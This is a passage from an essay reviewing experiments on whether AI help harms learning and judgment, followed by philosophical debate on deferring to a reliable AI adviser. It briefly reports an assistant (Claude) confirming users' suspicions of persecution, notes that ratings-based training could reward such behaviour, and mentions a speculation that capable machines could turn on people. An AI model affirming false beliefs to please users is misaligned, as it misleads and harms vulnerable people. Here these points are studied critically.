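Most of these doctors could already find polyps. The effect may differ for people who are still learning, and three groups of researchers have tested this in randomised experiments.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. It covered about fifty classrooms in a Turkish school and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints and had instructions designed to protect learning. Compared with students who had no AI, practice grades were 48 per cent higher for those using GPT Base and 127 per cent higher for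 those using GPT Tutor.

When the students then worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but students who had more than doubled their practice grades with it had no comparable advantage once it was gone. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have badly misjudged both groups. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned. The study's main weakness is that it covers only one school, a few topics and a model from 2023.

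*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter experiments with paid online volunteers. In the first, the researchers recruited 354 people and analysed data from 305. Everyone had 15 fraction problems to solve. For the first 12, one group had an assistant based on GPT-5 that gave the correct answer to anyone who asked. The researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

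This gap is probably larger than the true effect of the AI help, for a reason the researchers point out. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. Someone who couldn't add fractions would usually miss that cutoff in the control group, but could meet it in the AI group by copying the assistant's answers. This rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so those left in the control group were probably better at fractions from the start.

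For the second experiment, they recruited 667 people and analysed 585 after excluding those who failed an easy test beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank, with the AI group at 71 per cent and the control group at 77, and the difference in skipping (10 per cent against 7) was no longer statistically significant. For the third experiment, which used reading comprehension, they recruited 201 people and analysed 168. Those who had used AI answered 76 per cent of the final questions correctly and skipped 8 per cent, while the control group answered 89 per cent correctly and skipped 1 per cent.

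In the second experiment the researchers also asked people how they had used the assistant. The 61 per cent who had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so this result does not show that hints are harmless. The 37 people who said they had not used it at all solved 89 per cent, far more than the control group. Access to an assistant they did not use is very unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with.

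Those who asked for answers also scored 11 percentage points lower than on their own first test. The drop does not show that they lost skill, because the first test had only one-step problems and most of the final ones had several steps. The control group kept its score on the harder problems after working through 11 others and seeing the solution to each one they got wrong. The people who copied answers missed most of that practice.

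*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on professional learning, conducted for the AI company Anthropic. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper and Anthropic's summary give the gap as 17 per cent. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

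The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI encountered three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them alone. This fits the idea that people learn from correcting their own mistakes. How people used the assistant again seems to matter. Twelve programmers relied on it to write or repair their code. Shen and Tamkin sorted them into three subgroups, which averaged between 24 and 39 per cent on the quiz. Another twelve asked it about concepts or for explanations, and their subgroups averaged between 65 and 86 per cent. But each subgroup had only two to seven members, and here too people had chosen their own approach.

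Each group had 26 people, so chance differences between them could also have affected the results. Six programmers in the control group and three in the AI group got full marks on a preliminary test of related concepts. The programmers didn't need Trio for their jobs, so they had less reason to learn it than a new employee would.

AI help can also improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, against 1.85 per cent for those without any help. Together with the GPT Tutor result, this suggests that the damage comes from getting the answer before trying to find it, rather than from AI itself.

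Later work has similar findings but relies more on correlations. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, and then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse at the end, but they may have been the people who found the puzzles hard.

No experiment of this kind has lasted for years, but Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website for practising competitive programming, and it does not enforce any limit on AI use. Yao linked the users to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao interprets the results to mean that people who added AI to their practice get into the contests, while those who replaced practice with AI do not.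 This is the longest record available, but it cannot show what would have happened to the same people without AI. The programmers who kept practising may have been more talented or ambitious all along.

### Lost skill or less effort

To make the results easier to compare, the table gives each gap in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning that people did worse after having AI. The average person who had AI would rank 42nd from the bottom in a comparison group of 100 if the gap were 0.2, and 23rd if it were 0.74. The figures for the colonoscopy studies are approximate conversions from odds ratios.

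| Study | People tested | Exposure to AI | Gap without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Up to 35 minutes | 0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 305 volunteers | Part of a 13-minute session | 0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 168 volunteers | Part of a 13-minute session | 0.42 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 volunteers | Part of a 15-minute session | 0.20 |
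| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | About three months | 0.20 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 6 doctors | 100 to 312 examinations each | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 7 doctors | 69 to 107 examinations each | −0.02 (not significant) |

The longest exposures to AI help did not produce the largest gaps in skill, though we would expect them to if lost skill accumulated with use. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differ and small studies often overestimate an effect. But the short experiments mostly show people failing to learn a skill, while the longer studies mostly concern people who already had it. Nobody knows how long the effects of the short experiments last, because the researchers tested people immediately. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the difference would have lasted even a few hours.

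Their scores also mix ability with willingness to try, since a skipped problem counts as unsolved. In all three experiments, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in correct answers (9 points against 17, 3 against 6, and 7 against 13). The volunteers knew their pay did not depend on their answers, so they had no financial reason to keep trying. A nurse who skips a fraction problem in an online survey may still work it out when a patient's dose depends on it.

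Lower effort could still matter in the long run. Liu and colleagues suggest that an assistant that finishes a task in seconds changes people's sense of how long the task should take. Working alone then feels harder, so they ask for help again. If so, impatience could lead people to practise less and less and eventually lose skill. Their experiments did not test this explanation, and a single session could not show such a gradual decline.

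*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. Companies' usage data cover millions of people, but they record what people produce with AI, not what they could do without it. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves widespread erosion of learning.

### From polyps and fractions to judgment

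All the tasks in these studies have answers that an examiner can check. Doctors have to spot polyps, and volunteers have to follow a procedure for dividing fractions. Neither task requires a judgment such as whether a guideline was meant for a particular patient. The reading questions come a little closer to this, because they are about how one author would reply to another, but each has one correct option out of four.

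It is hard to say whether judgment would last longer or fade sooner than these skills. The pilots' experience suggests that judgment may be fragile, since their thinking suffered more than their hand-flying. But people exercise some moral judgment in everyday life, whereas doctors practice colonoscopy only at work. The studies support one assumption of the argument about judgment, that someone can produce good results with a machine while learning very little, but they do not show that this holds for learning what matters in a difficult case.

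### Why dependence needs its own argument

Withdrawal tests measure what people can do without AI help, but if AI superiority lasted, people would normally keep that help. Driving examiners let people who need glasses to read road signs wear them during the test. Similarly, a lower detection rate without AI harms patients only if clinicians sometimes work without it.

The operators Bainbridge described needed unaided skill because they had to take over whatever the machine could not handle. Persistent superiority, as defined here, extends to new situations, so an emergency would not by itself be a reason to call in a person. Her argument would still apply to breakdowns, and to what could be a long transition in which machines are better at most things but still fail at some.

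A withdrawal test measures dependence, but it doesn't show that dependence is bad. Dependence would be bad if the help could fail, or if whoever controls it could withdraw it or threaten to. The tests would then be directly useful, since they would indicate how many patients a breakdown would put at risk. Dependence would also be bad if people needed the unaided skill for tasks they still have, such as catching a bad recommendation or explaining a refusal to a patient's family. The tests are only indirect evidence of how well people do these tasks. A member of the transplant committee might decide badly alone but review recommendations well, or decide well alone but approve whatever the AI adviser recommends. To find out, researchers have to test her with the adviser running, as studies of people who accept wrong AI answers do.

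### What a study of judgment would have to measure

Suppose a researcher wanted to test whether ten years with the adviser had weakened the committee's judgment. She could not measure it by agreement with the adviser, because a member who copied every recommendation would score perfectly. Survival figures would not be enough either, because they do not show whether the committee treated patients fairly.

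She could instead write pairs of files that differ in one respect. In one version, all the appointments a man missed were on weekday mornings, when he was at work. In the other, they were in the evening and he lived next door to the clinic. A member with good judgment should treat these as different cases. Other pairs would differ only in something irrelevant, such as the patient's surname, and the member should treat those files alike. The researcher doesn't have to know whether the man should get a liver, only which facts matter, though people will sometimes disagree about that too.

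Nothing in the file should point to the important fact, because noticing it is part of the skill. Members should also explain their votes to someone who disagrees with them. Raters who don't know which members had worked with the adviser could then assess whether each explanation is specific to the case or would fit any case. Those raters should have learned to judge before the adviser came, or they might share the blind spots of the people they assess.

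To find out what caused any difference, she would need to assign members at random. Some would decide each file before seeing the recommendation, some would only approve or reject it, and some would also have to study the adviser's reasons. Each group would need both beginners and experienced members, and she would have to test everyone at the start and repeatedly over several years, sometimes with the adviser and sometimes without it. To separate effort from ability, she could give participants a reason to answer well and then give everyone the same short retraining. Members who recovered within a week had probably lost a habit, while those who needed a year had lost the skill or never had it.

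Such a study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the size found in the second fraction experiment. No hospital has that many committee members, but a country could run the study with junior judges or with officials who decide on benefits, especially if it introduced the adviser in some offices several years before others. It would have to plan the study before the first offices got the adviser, because afterwards nobody could measure how well their staff had judged without it.

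## Deferring to an adviser that is usually right

Simple arithmetic shows that a member of the transplant committee is usually right to follow the adviser. This would make it harder for people to keep practising their judgment.

### When overriding pays

Suppose every file poses a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. A member working alone gets 80 per cent right and the adviser gets 95 per cent. Their errors are independent, meaning that the adviser is as likely to be wrong on the files she gets wrong as on the others. In 100 files, both are right in 76 and both are wrong in 1. They disagree in the other 23, and the adviser is right in 19 of those.

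A member who always follows the adviser is therefore right 95 times, and one who always follows her own view is right 80 times. She could also override the adviser only when she feels sure, but to beat 95 she would have to be very good at telling when she is right. If she overrode it in 3 of the 4 disagreements where it is wrong and in only 4 of the 19 where it is right, that would be impressive. But she would still get only 94 right, one fewer than if she had never overridden it, because the adviser is right in most of their disagreements.

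Overriding the adviser improves her decisions only when her grounds in the particular case are stronger than the adviser's. If she is right 99 per cent of the time on one kind of file and the adviser is still right 95 per cent of the time, she will be right in about 84 per cent of their disagreements on those files. Her usual 80 per cent would be enough on files where the adviser is right only 70 per cent of the time. A general feeling of confidence does not give her stronger grounds, because people also feel confident when they are wrong.

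In practice, the member's and the adviser's errors will rarely be independent, since both read the same file and may have learned from the same past decisions. The table keeps each one's accuracy fixed and varies how many of the 100 files both get wrong.

| Files both get wrong | Disagreements | Adviser right | Member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 (independent errors) | 23 | 19 | 4 |
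| 3 | 19 | 17 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

In every row, the adviser is right in 15 more of the disagreements than she is, because that is the gap between 95 and 80. But the value of her opinion changes from row to row. When their errors are independent, they are right in 76 of the 77 files on which they agree, so her agreement is good evidence that the adviser is right. In the last row, she never catches the adviser's mistakes, so her agreement adds no assurance.

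Independence matters even more for a committee. If three members with independent errors each reached the opposite conclusion from the adviser, they would be right about 77 per cent of the time. A majority vote of seven such members would be right 96.7 per cent of the time without any adviser. These figures are too high for real members, who share training and files. But if they all read the recommendation first and follow it, they lose whatever independence they have, and the committee loses the votes that could have corrected the adviser, even though deferring is a sensible choice for each member.

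A member may also have information the adviser lacks. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. However good the formula, nobody should rely on it after hearing that the professor has just broken his leg. A member may have learned that the man who missed his appointments now has a sister to drive him. Usually she should tell the adviser and ask again. But some information is hard to put into a file, such as how the man looked when she asked about his drinking. She may then have good reason to override the adviser. The danger is that she will start seeing reasons to override where there are none.

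All these figures make sense only if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on who decides. The patient may face a different kind of question, such as whether he wants a transplant and a lifetime of medication or a shorter life away from hospitals. An adviser might predict better than he can which choice he would regret. But he may not have fully settled what he cares about until he chooses, and then it is unclear what it would mean for the adviser to be right 95 per cent of the time. Even if the adviser predicted correctly, the patient might want the course of his life to depend on his own decision.

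### Replacing one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based his theory of authority on a similar comparison between following someone and deciding alone. Under the "normal justification thesis" in his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*, a party normally has authority over someone if she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. For the committee, those reasons include the patients' needs and their chances of survival. An adviser passes this test if its recommendations are right 95 per cent of the time and the member's own decisions 80 per cent, although Raz was thinking mainly of governments, and an adviser that only recommends doesn't issue directives.

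Raz also held that an authority's directive pre-empts the reasons it is based on, meaning that it replaces those reasons rather than being weighed against them. Someone who reopens the question every time, and follows her own view whenever it seems stronger, will bring back the mistakes she accepted the authority to avoid. She can still reject a clear mistake, which Raz distinguishes from a large one. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the sum is clearly wrong even if it is off by very little, whereas a sum that is off by thousands may look fine until someone adds the numbers again. In the same way, a member can reject a recommendation to list a patient who died last week without reassessing the medical evidence.

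In a 2006 paper, *The Problem of Authority*, Raz added a second condition, that the thesis applies only to matters on which it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. Most people would say they should choose their own spouse, even if their parents would choose better. If AI superiority lasted, AI systems would meet the first condition almost everywhere, so the second would set most of the limits on their authority. Raz doesn't list the matters that people should decide for themselves. A patient's choice between a longer and an easier life is plausibly one of them. The committee's decisions are less plausible candidates, because other people have to live with the results.

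Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from action to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Suppose I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself. Zagzebski holds that the authority's belief then gives me a reason that replaces my own reasons on the question. In the yes-or-no example, this is right about how a committee member should vote, because her own view never outweighs the adviser's, but wrong about how sure she should be. The adviser's recommendation is about 99 per cent likely to be right when her own reading agrees with it and about 83 per cent likely when it doesn't. Members who have put their own reasons aside cannot tell these two kinds of file apart, although at 83 per cent the committee might well order another test before denying a man a liver.

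Jennifer Lackey rejects the idea that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) and later work on what she calls predatory experts, she argues that people who defer in this way have no grounds left for rejecting a monstrous claim from the authority. A churchgoer whose pastor tells her that women are morally inferior should be able to use what she already knows about women to reject the claim. Lackey thinks experts should be advisers whose testimony people treat as evidence, sometimes very strong evidence, and weigh with everything else they know, as jurors are supposed to do with an expert witness.

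A defender of Zagzebski can answer that the churchgoer is free to stop treating the pastor as an authority once she conscientiously judges that he doesn't deserve it. But the best grounds for that judgment may be the reasons she put aside when she deferred to him. If AI systems are assumed to be well-meaning, none of them is a predator like the pastor, but people would still need some way to find out that a particular system fits the assumption.

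Lackey's alternative also has a drawback. The member who ended up with 94 correct answers was weighing the adviser's recommendations as evidence, and patients were worse off as a result. The members could avoid most of that harm by forming a view before they see the recommendation, normally voting with the adviser, and rechecking the files on which they disagree with it. Their own reasons would then still serve as a check, though they would have to spend time reading every file.

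### Correct verdicts without understanding

The member might also want to know why a verdict is right. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argued that hearing a moral truth from someone reliable is not enough to know why it is true. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. She asks a friend she knows to be reliable instead of thinking them through. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

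Eleanor may have a true belief, and Hills allows that she may even have knowledge. But Hills thinks moral understanding is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case in which the reasons differ. Eleanor might not know whether her new belief applies to oysters, or to an animal that died in an accident. Hills thinks people have strong reasons to seek moral understanding because they need it to justify themselves to others, and because an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.

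Paulina Sliwa replied in her 2012 paper *In Defense of Moral Testimony* that people often ask each other for moral advice and that there is usually nothing wrong with it. For example, a manager might want to dismiss an employee but suspect that she simply dislikes him. If she asks a fair-minded colleague what to do and follows the answer, she shows that she cares about treating the employee rightly. On this view, if Eleanor's conduct seems odd, the fault may lie in something other than her reliance on testimony, such as the fact that she didn't bother to think.

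Sliwa is persuasive about the manager, but the manager already understands most of what matters in the case and asks only because she distrusts her own feelings. If AI remained superior, people would have the same reason to ask about nearly every serious question, including questions they have never learned to think about. Sliwa's defence of occasional advice doesn't show that someone who relied on advice entirely could still act well.

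The adviser could also give its reasons. A member who reads that the man's appointments were all during his working hours may see for herself why this matters and look for it in the next file. She then gains some of the abilities Hills describes. But this works only if there are reasons a person can follow. If the verdict depends on thousands of weak statistical patterns, she may get a correct answer without being able to understand why it is correct.

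Understanding may also matter to the person the decision affects. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that people in some roles, such as judges and doctors, owe a human decision to the people they decide about, at least in some high-stakes cases. Someone has to appreciate what the decision means for this particular person and take responsibility for it. If nobody does, she argues, the person is denied a basic form of respect, even if human experts agree that the AI decided correctly. She wants public debate to settle which cases qualify.

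If her argument is right, the patient has a claim to a human decision, but not obviously to one made without help. A member could study the file, follow the adviser and then explain the refusal to the man's family. She plausibly bears the weight of the decision if she understands why he was refused, but she is closer to a messenger if she can tell them only that the adviser is usually right.

### Following answers that are wrong

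In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps control of the reasoning.

Their three experiments involved 1,372 people and used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult an AI assistant on each puzzle. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the correct answer about half the time and the tempting one otherwise, with a short explanation in both cases.

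In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to the assistant solved 71 per cent when its answer was correct and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They were also more confident (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without AI), and their confidence did not fall reliably as the assistant made more errors.

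The 80 per cent figure overstates how often people deferred to the assistant. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, so some participants who gave those answers would have done so anyway. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm.

The experiment also shows that whether people defer too much depends on how often the adviser is right. Averaged over the assistant's correct and wrong answers, people who had it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, slightly more than the 46 per cent solved without it, even though it was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would solve about 69 per cent. They could reach 95 per cent by always asking it and following its answer, so judged by accuracy alone, they would be deferring too little.

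In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the correct ones (92 per cent against 88), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because the experiment tested the money and the feedback together, we cannot tell which of them helped. A transplant committee has plenty of motivation but waits years to find out whether its decisions were right.

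Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw says the main issue is calibration, or knowing when AI is helping people think and when it is thinking for them.

People can also respond to a hard question by admitting they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes this less common. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

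In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3 per cent. An earlier, similar experiment found a fall from 36 to 6 per cent. When the researchers displayed the AI's answer automatically, the rate fell from 35 to 1 per cent. This suggests that a hospital should think carefully before printing an AI's recommendation on the first page of every file.

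People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the later experiments, when no money was at stake, they answered 9 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 28 per cent for people without AI. Some must have abandoned correct answers they would otherwise have given. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

The researchers also paid people 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. People then asked for advice less often and were more accurate. In one of these experiments, the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 2 to 8 per cent with AI, and from 32 to 41 per cent without it. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to suspend judgment, not their capacity to do so. The effect of the payments supports this, but none of the experiments lasted long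 enough to show what happens to the capacity over time.

Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that this reliance could not have been sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. When the researchers tried several leading AI models on these questions, the models often answered most of them correctly, so someone with experience of such models had some reason to trust the advice. What people ought to do depends on what they could have known, and these participants had little to judge the advice by except how plausible it sounded.

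If a film adviser really were right 95 per cent of the time, people should almost never say "I don't know", because they could give its answer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test a reliable system. Even with a reliable adviser, the committee could lose useful warnings. When a member admits that she cannot decide a file, her colleagues learn that it needs more work. If everyone confidently repeats the recommendation instead, they will not notice that the file is hard.

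### Deference at work and in private life

These experiments used short tasks designed to mislead people. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people in professional and office jobs about their real work. The participants described 936 tasks for which they had used AI. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. According to Live Science's *Using AI reduces your critical thinking skills, Microsoft study warns*, participants reported no critical thinking for 40 per cent of the tasks.

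That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because having an AI tidy up a routine email doesn't take much critical thinking. The survey also relied on self-reports, and Lee and colleagues note that people are poor at observing their own thinking. They add that someone who uses an AI's text unedited may have thought carefully before deciding that it needed no changes. Sensible people would also show the same link between confidence and scrutiny if their confidence was justified. To find out whether it was, the researchers would have had to check the AI's work as well as the workers' impressions.

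In the survey, people who still thought critically described setting goals for the AI, checking its claims against other sources and fitting its output to their purpose. This is a kind of judgment, though it resembles what Aristotle called understanding, the ability to assess what someone else has proposed.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at what people actually wrote to an AI. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. An automated system rated each conversation for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

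- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or government agencies were secretly persecuting them.
- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
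- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that should express the user's own values, for example by having the AI write every message to a romantic interest and sending them unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. The researchers calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

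The researchers call these distortions "potential" because they usually could not see what people did next. They found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent messages drafted by the AI and regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgments in this sample. They regard these rates as lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may not return to the conversation to mention it.

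In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when users had apparently acted against their values or accepted moral judgments that were not their own, but above average when they had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed the error. A company that trained its AI on such ratings alone might therefore reward the wrong behaviour. The researchers also acknowledge that the ratings may simply reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

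Among conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. The study covers only one company's assistant, and two of its four authors worked for that company. Another version of Claude assessed severity, although it was within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time. Because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, they could not tell whether someone was letting the assistant handle a single awkward message or most of their private life.

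Unlike the experiments, this study is partly about deference to advice that may have been good. Sharma and colleagues consider deference disempowering only if it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. A user who asks whether to leave her husband and follows the answer would count as having handed over a value judgment, even if the answer was wise. This worry is close to Raz's second condition because it is about who decides, so a more accurate AI would not remove it. But the study can't show that these users were wrong to ask, since some may have had nobody better to turn to.

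### Knowing when to stop deferring

The experiments therefore mostly show that people follow fluent but wrong answers, which is different from following a system with a good record. People can also follow a reliable adviser too little. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion when moving further would have made them more accurate. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often went back to human forecasts, even after seeing that the algorithm did better.

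Someone who defers wisely follows the adviser because of its record and would stop if the record got worse. To her, though, this feels much like giving in to a fluent answer, because in both cases she reads a plausible recommendation and accepts it. The difference is whether she, or someone she has good reason to trust, would notice if the adviser began to fail.

Members' own opinions are a poor way to detect a decline in the adviser's accuracy. Suppose its accuracy dropped from 95 to 85 per cent while a member's stayed at 80, with independent errors. Their disagreements would rise from 23 to 29 in 100 files, an increase that could easily happen by chance. If she read the recommendation before forming a view, disagreements might not increase at all. Reviewers who compared the recommendations with patients' outcomes would notice the decline much sooner, because they would find about 15 errors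 in 100 files instead of 5.

Such reviews work for survival but not for questions of fairness. The committee could check the adviser's answers to those questions only against careful human judgment, so it has most reason to keep deciding these files for itself before it looks at the recommendation.

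## Where people could still practise judgment

A transplant committee that leaves its files to an AI adviser gains time, which its members could spend on other decisions. Accountants kept thinking after spreadsheets took over their sums, and many people expect that as AI takes over some decisions, people will likewise use their judgment on others. That is possible only if there are other decisions left for people to make.

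### Danaher's three arenas

Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, accepts this reply for any single task. Driving calls for moral agency, because a driver has to consider other people on the road. Someone who no longer drives can be considerate elsewhere, and may even have more energy for it. Danaher's worry is that robots and AI are entering all the main areas of life at once. People would then live more and more like young children, who receive benefits from others instead of setting and pursuing goals of their own. He calls this a "crisis of moral patiency" and argues for it as follows:

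1. Anything that threatens to suppress people's moral agency threatens some of the basic values of their civilisation.
2. Present and likely future trends in robotics and AI will suppress it.
3. Those trends therefore threaten some of these basic values.

He supports the first premise in several ways. According to virtue ethics, a good life consists in developing traits such as courage and honesty. Liberal states leave citizens alone because they presume that citizens can run their own lives. Much of moral progress has consisted in recognising the agency of people who had been denied it, such as slaves and women. These points don't all support the same conclusion. A good life in Aristotle's sense requires people to use their agency, but a citizen who does nothing all day still has the right to be left alone.

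The second premise depends on three arenas. The first is work, where people provide for others, support their families and develop virtues. If machines took most jobs, a basic income could replace the wages, but Danaher thinks people would then be receiving a benefit instead of producing something valuable. He admits that many jobs are miserable and that losing them could free people for more important things. That would help only if people could still do those things.

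Public decisions are the second arena. Governments already use algorithms to find possible tax cheats, and Danaher expects officials to rely on such systems more as the world becomes more complex. Suppose an algorithm recommends that an official refuse someone welfare because of suspected fraud. If the official doesn't understand the recommendation and can't challenge it, Danaher thinks she is little more than a "rubber stamp". A few programmers might keep a meaningful role, at least until machines surpassed them too.

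That leaves private life, where people could still look after their health, make art and form relationships. But dating services already choose whom people meet, and fitness devices prompt them to exercise. Danaher expects AI assistants to take over more of the thinking and effort through which people develop courage and perseverance.

People could lose the chance to practise judgment at work and in government without choosing to. An employer can replace a worker who wants to stay, and a government can automate an office whatever its staff think. In private life, people would lose that chance only if they let it happen, because nobody has to ask an assistant how to answer a friend's message.

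### Whether people would refuse

Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, replies that Danaher has not ruled out the possibility that the machines might be unfriendly. Robots that could replace every worker could also replace soldiers and police officers, so they could attack people. People would then either have to fight, which would take a great deal of agency, or be killed, and in neither case would the problem be passivity. Chan also suspects that machines creative enough to replace managers and politicians could consider aims that are bad for people. This challenges the assumption that the machines are friendly, but not Danaher's claim about what people would lose if they were.

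The other possibility is that people would refuse to rely on AI so heavily. Chan appeals to a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted and asked whether they should plug in for life. Chan uses the case to predict what people would do, though philosophers usually use it to discuss the value of pleasure. Many readers say they wouldn't plug in, because they want to live their own lives and to be a certain kind of person. For the same reasons, Chan expects many people to reject an assistant that ran their lives. Some might give in when the temptation was real, but Chan thinks Danaher has to show that most would.

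Danaher also allows that people could refuse. He says robots would suppress people's moral agency without removing their status as agents, and he ends by urging people to exercise their agency now. He and Chan therefore disagree mainly about how likely people are to resist. Some evidence so far supports Chan. In Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude, at most about one in a thousand had severe potential for users to hand over personal decisions or actions, but those users did not have an assistant that was better than they were at nearly everything.

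The experience machine is also a poor guide to how people would come to rely on an assistant. Nozick's readers face a single decision about their whole lives, and they know what they would be giving up. Someone with an assistant decides only whether to ask about this message or this quarrel, and each time she may have a good reason to ask. What people are used to also affects their choice. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they had been living in the machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half preferred to stay connected. Children who grow up with a superior assistant would be in a similar position, because refusing it would mean giving up the only life they know.

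Even if people could always refuse an AI assistant's help, they might not judge well without it. Danaher, like Mill, compares moral agency to a muscle. Someone who had used an assistant since age six would still be a moral agent, but she might have to learn at forty what others learned as teenagers.

### Choosing the ends and deciding what to delegate

People might instead keep the role of choosing the goals and leave the rest to machines. The transplant committee could tell its adviser to save as many years of life as possible, and the adviser could work out which patients to list.

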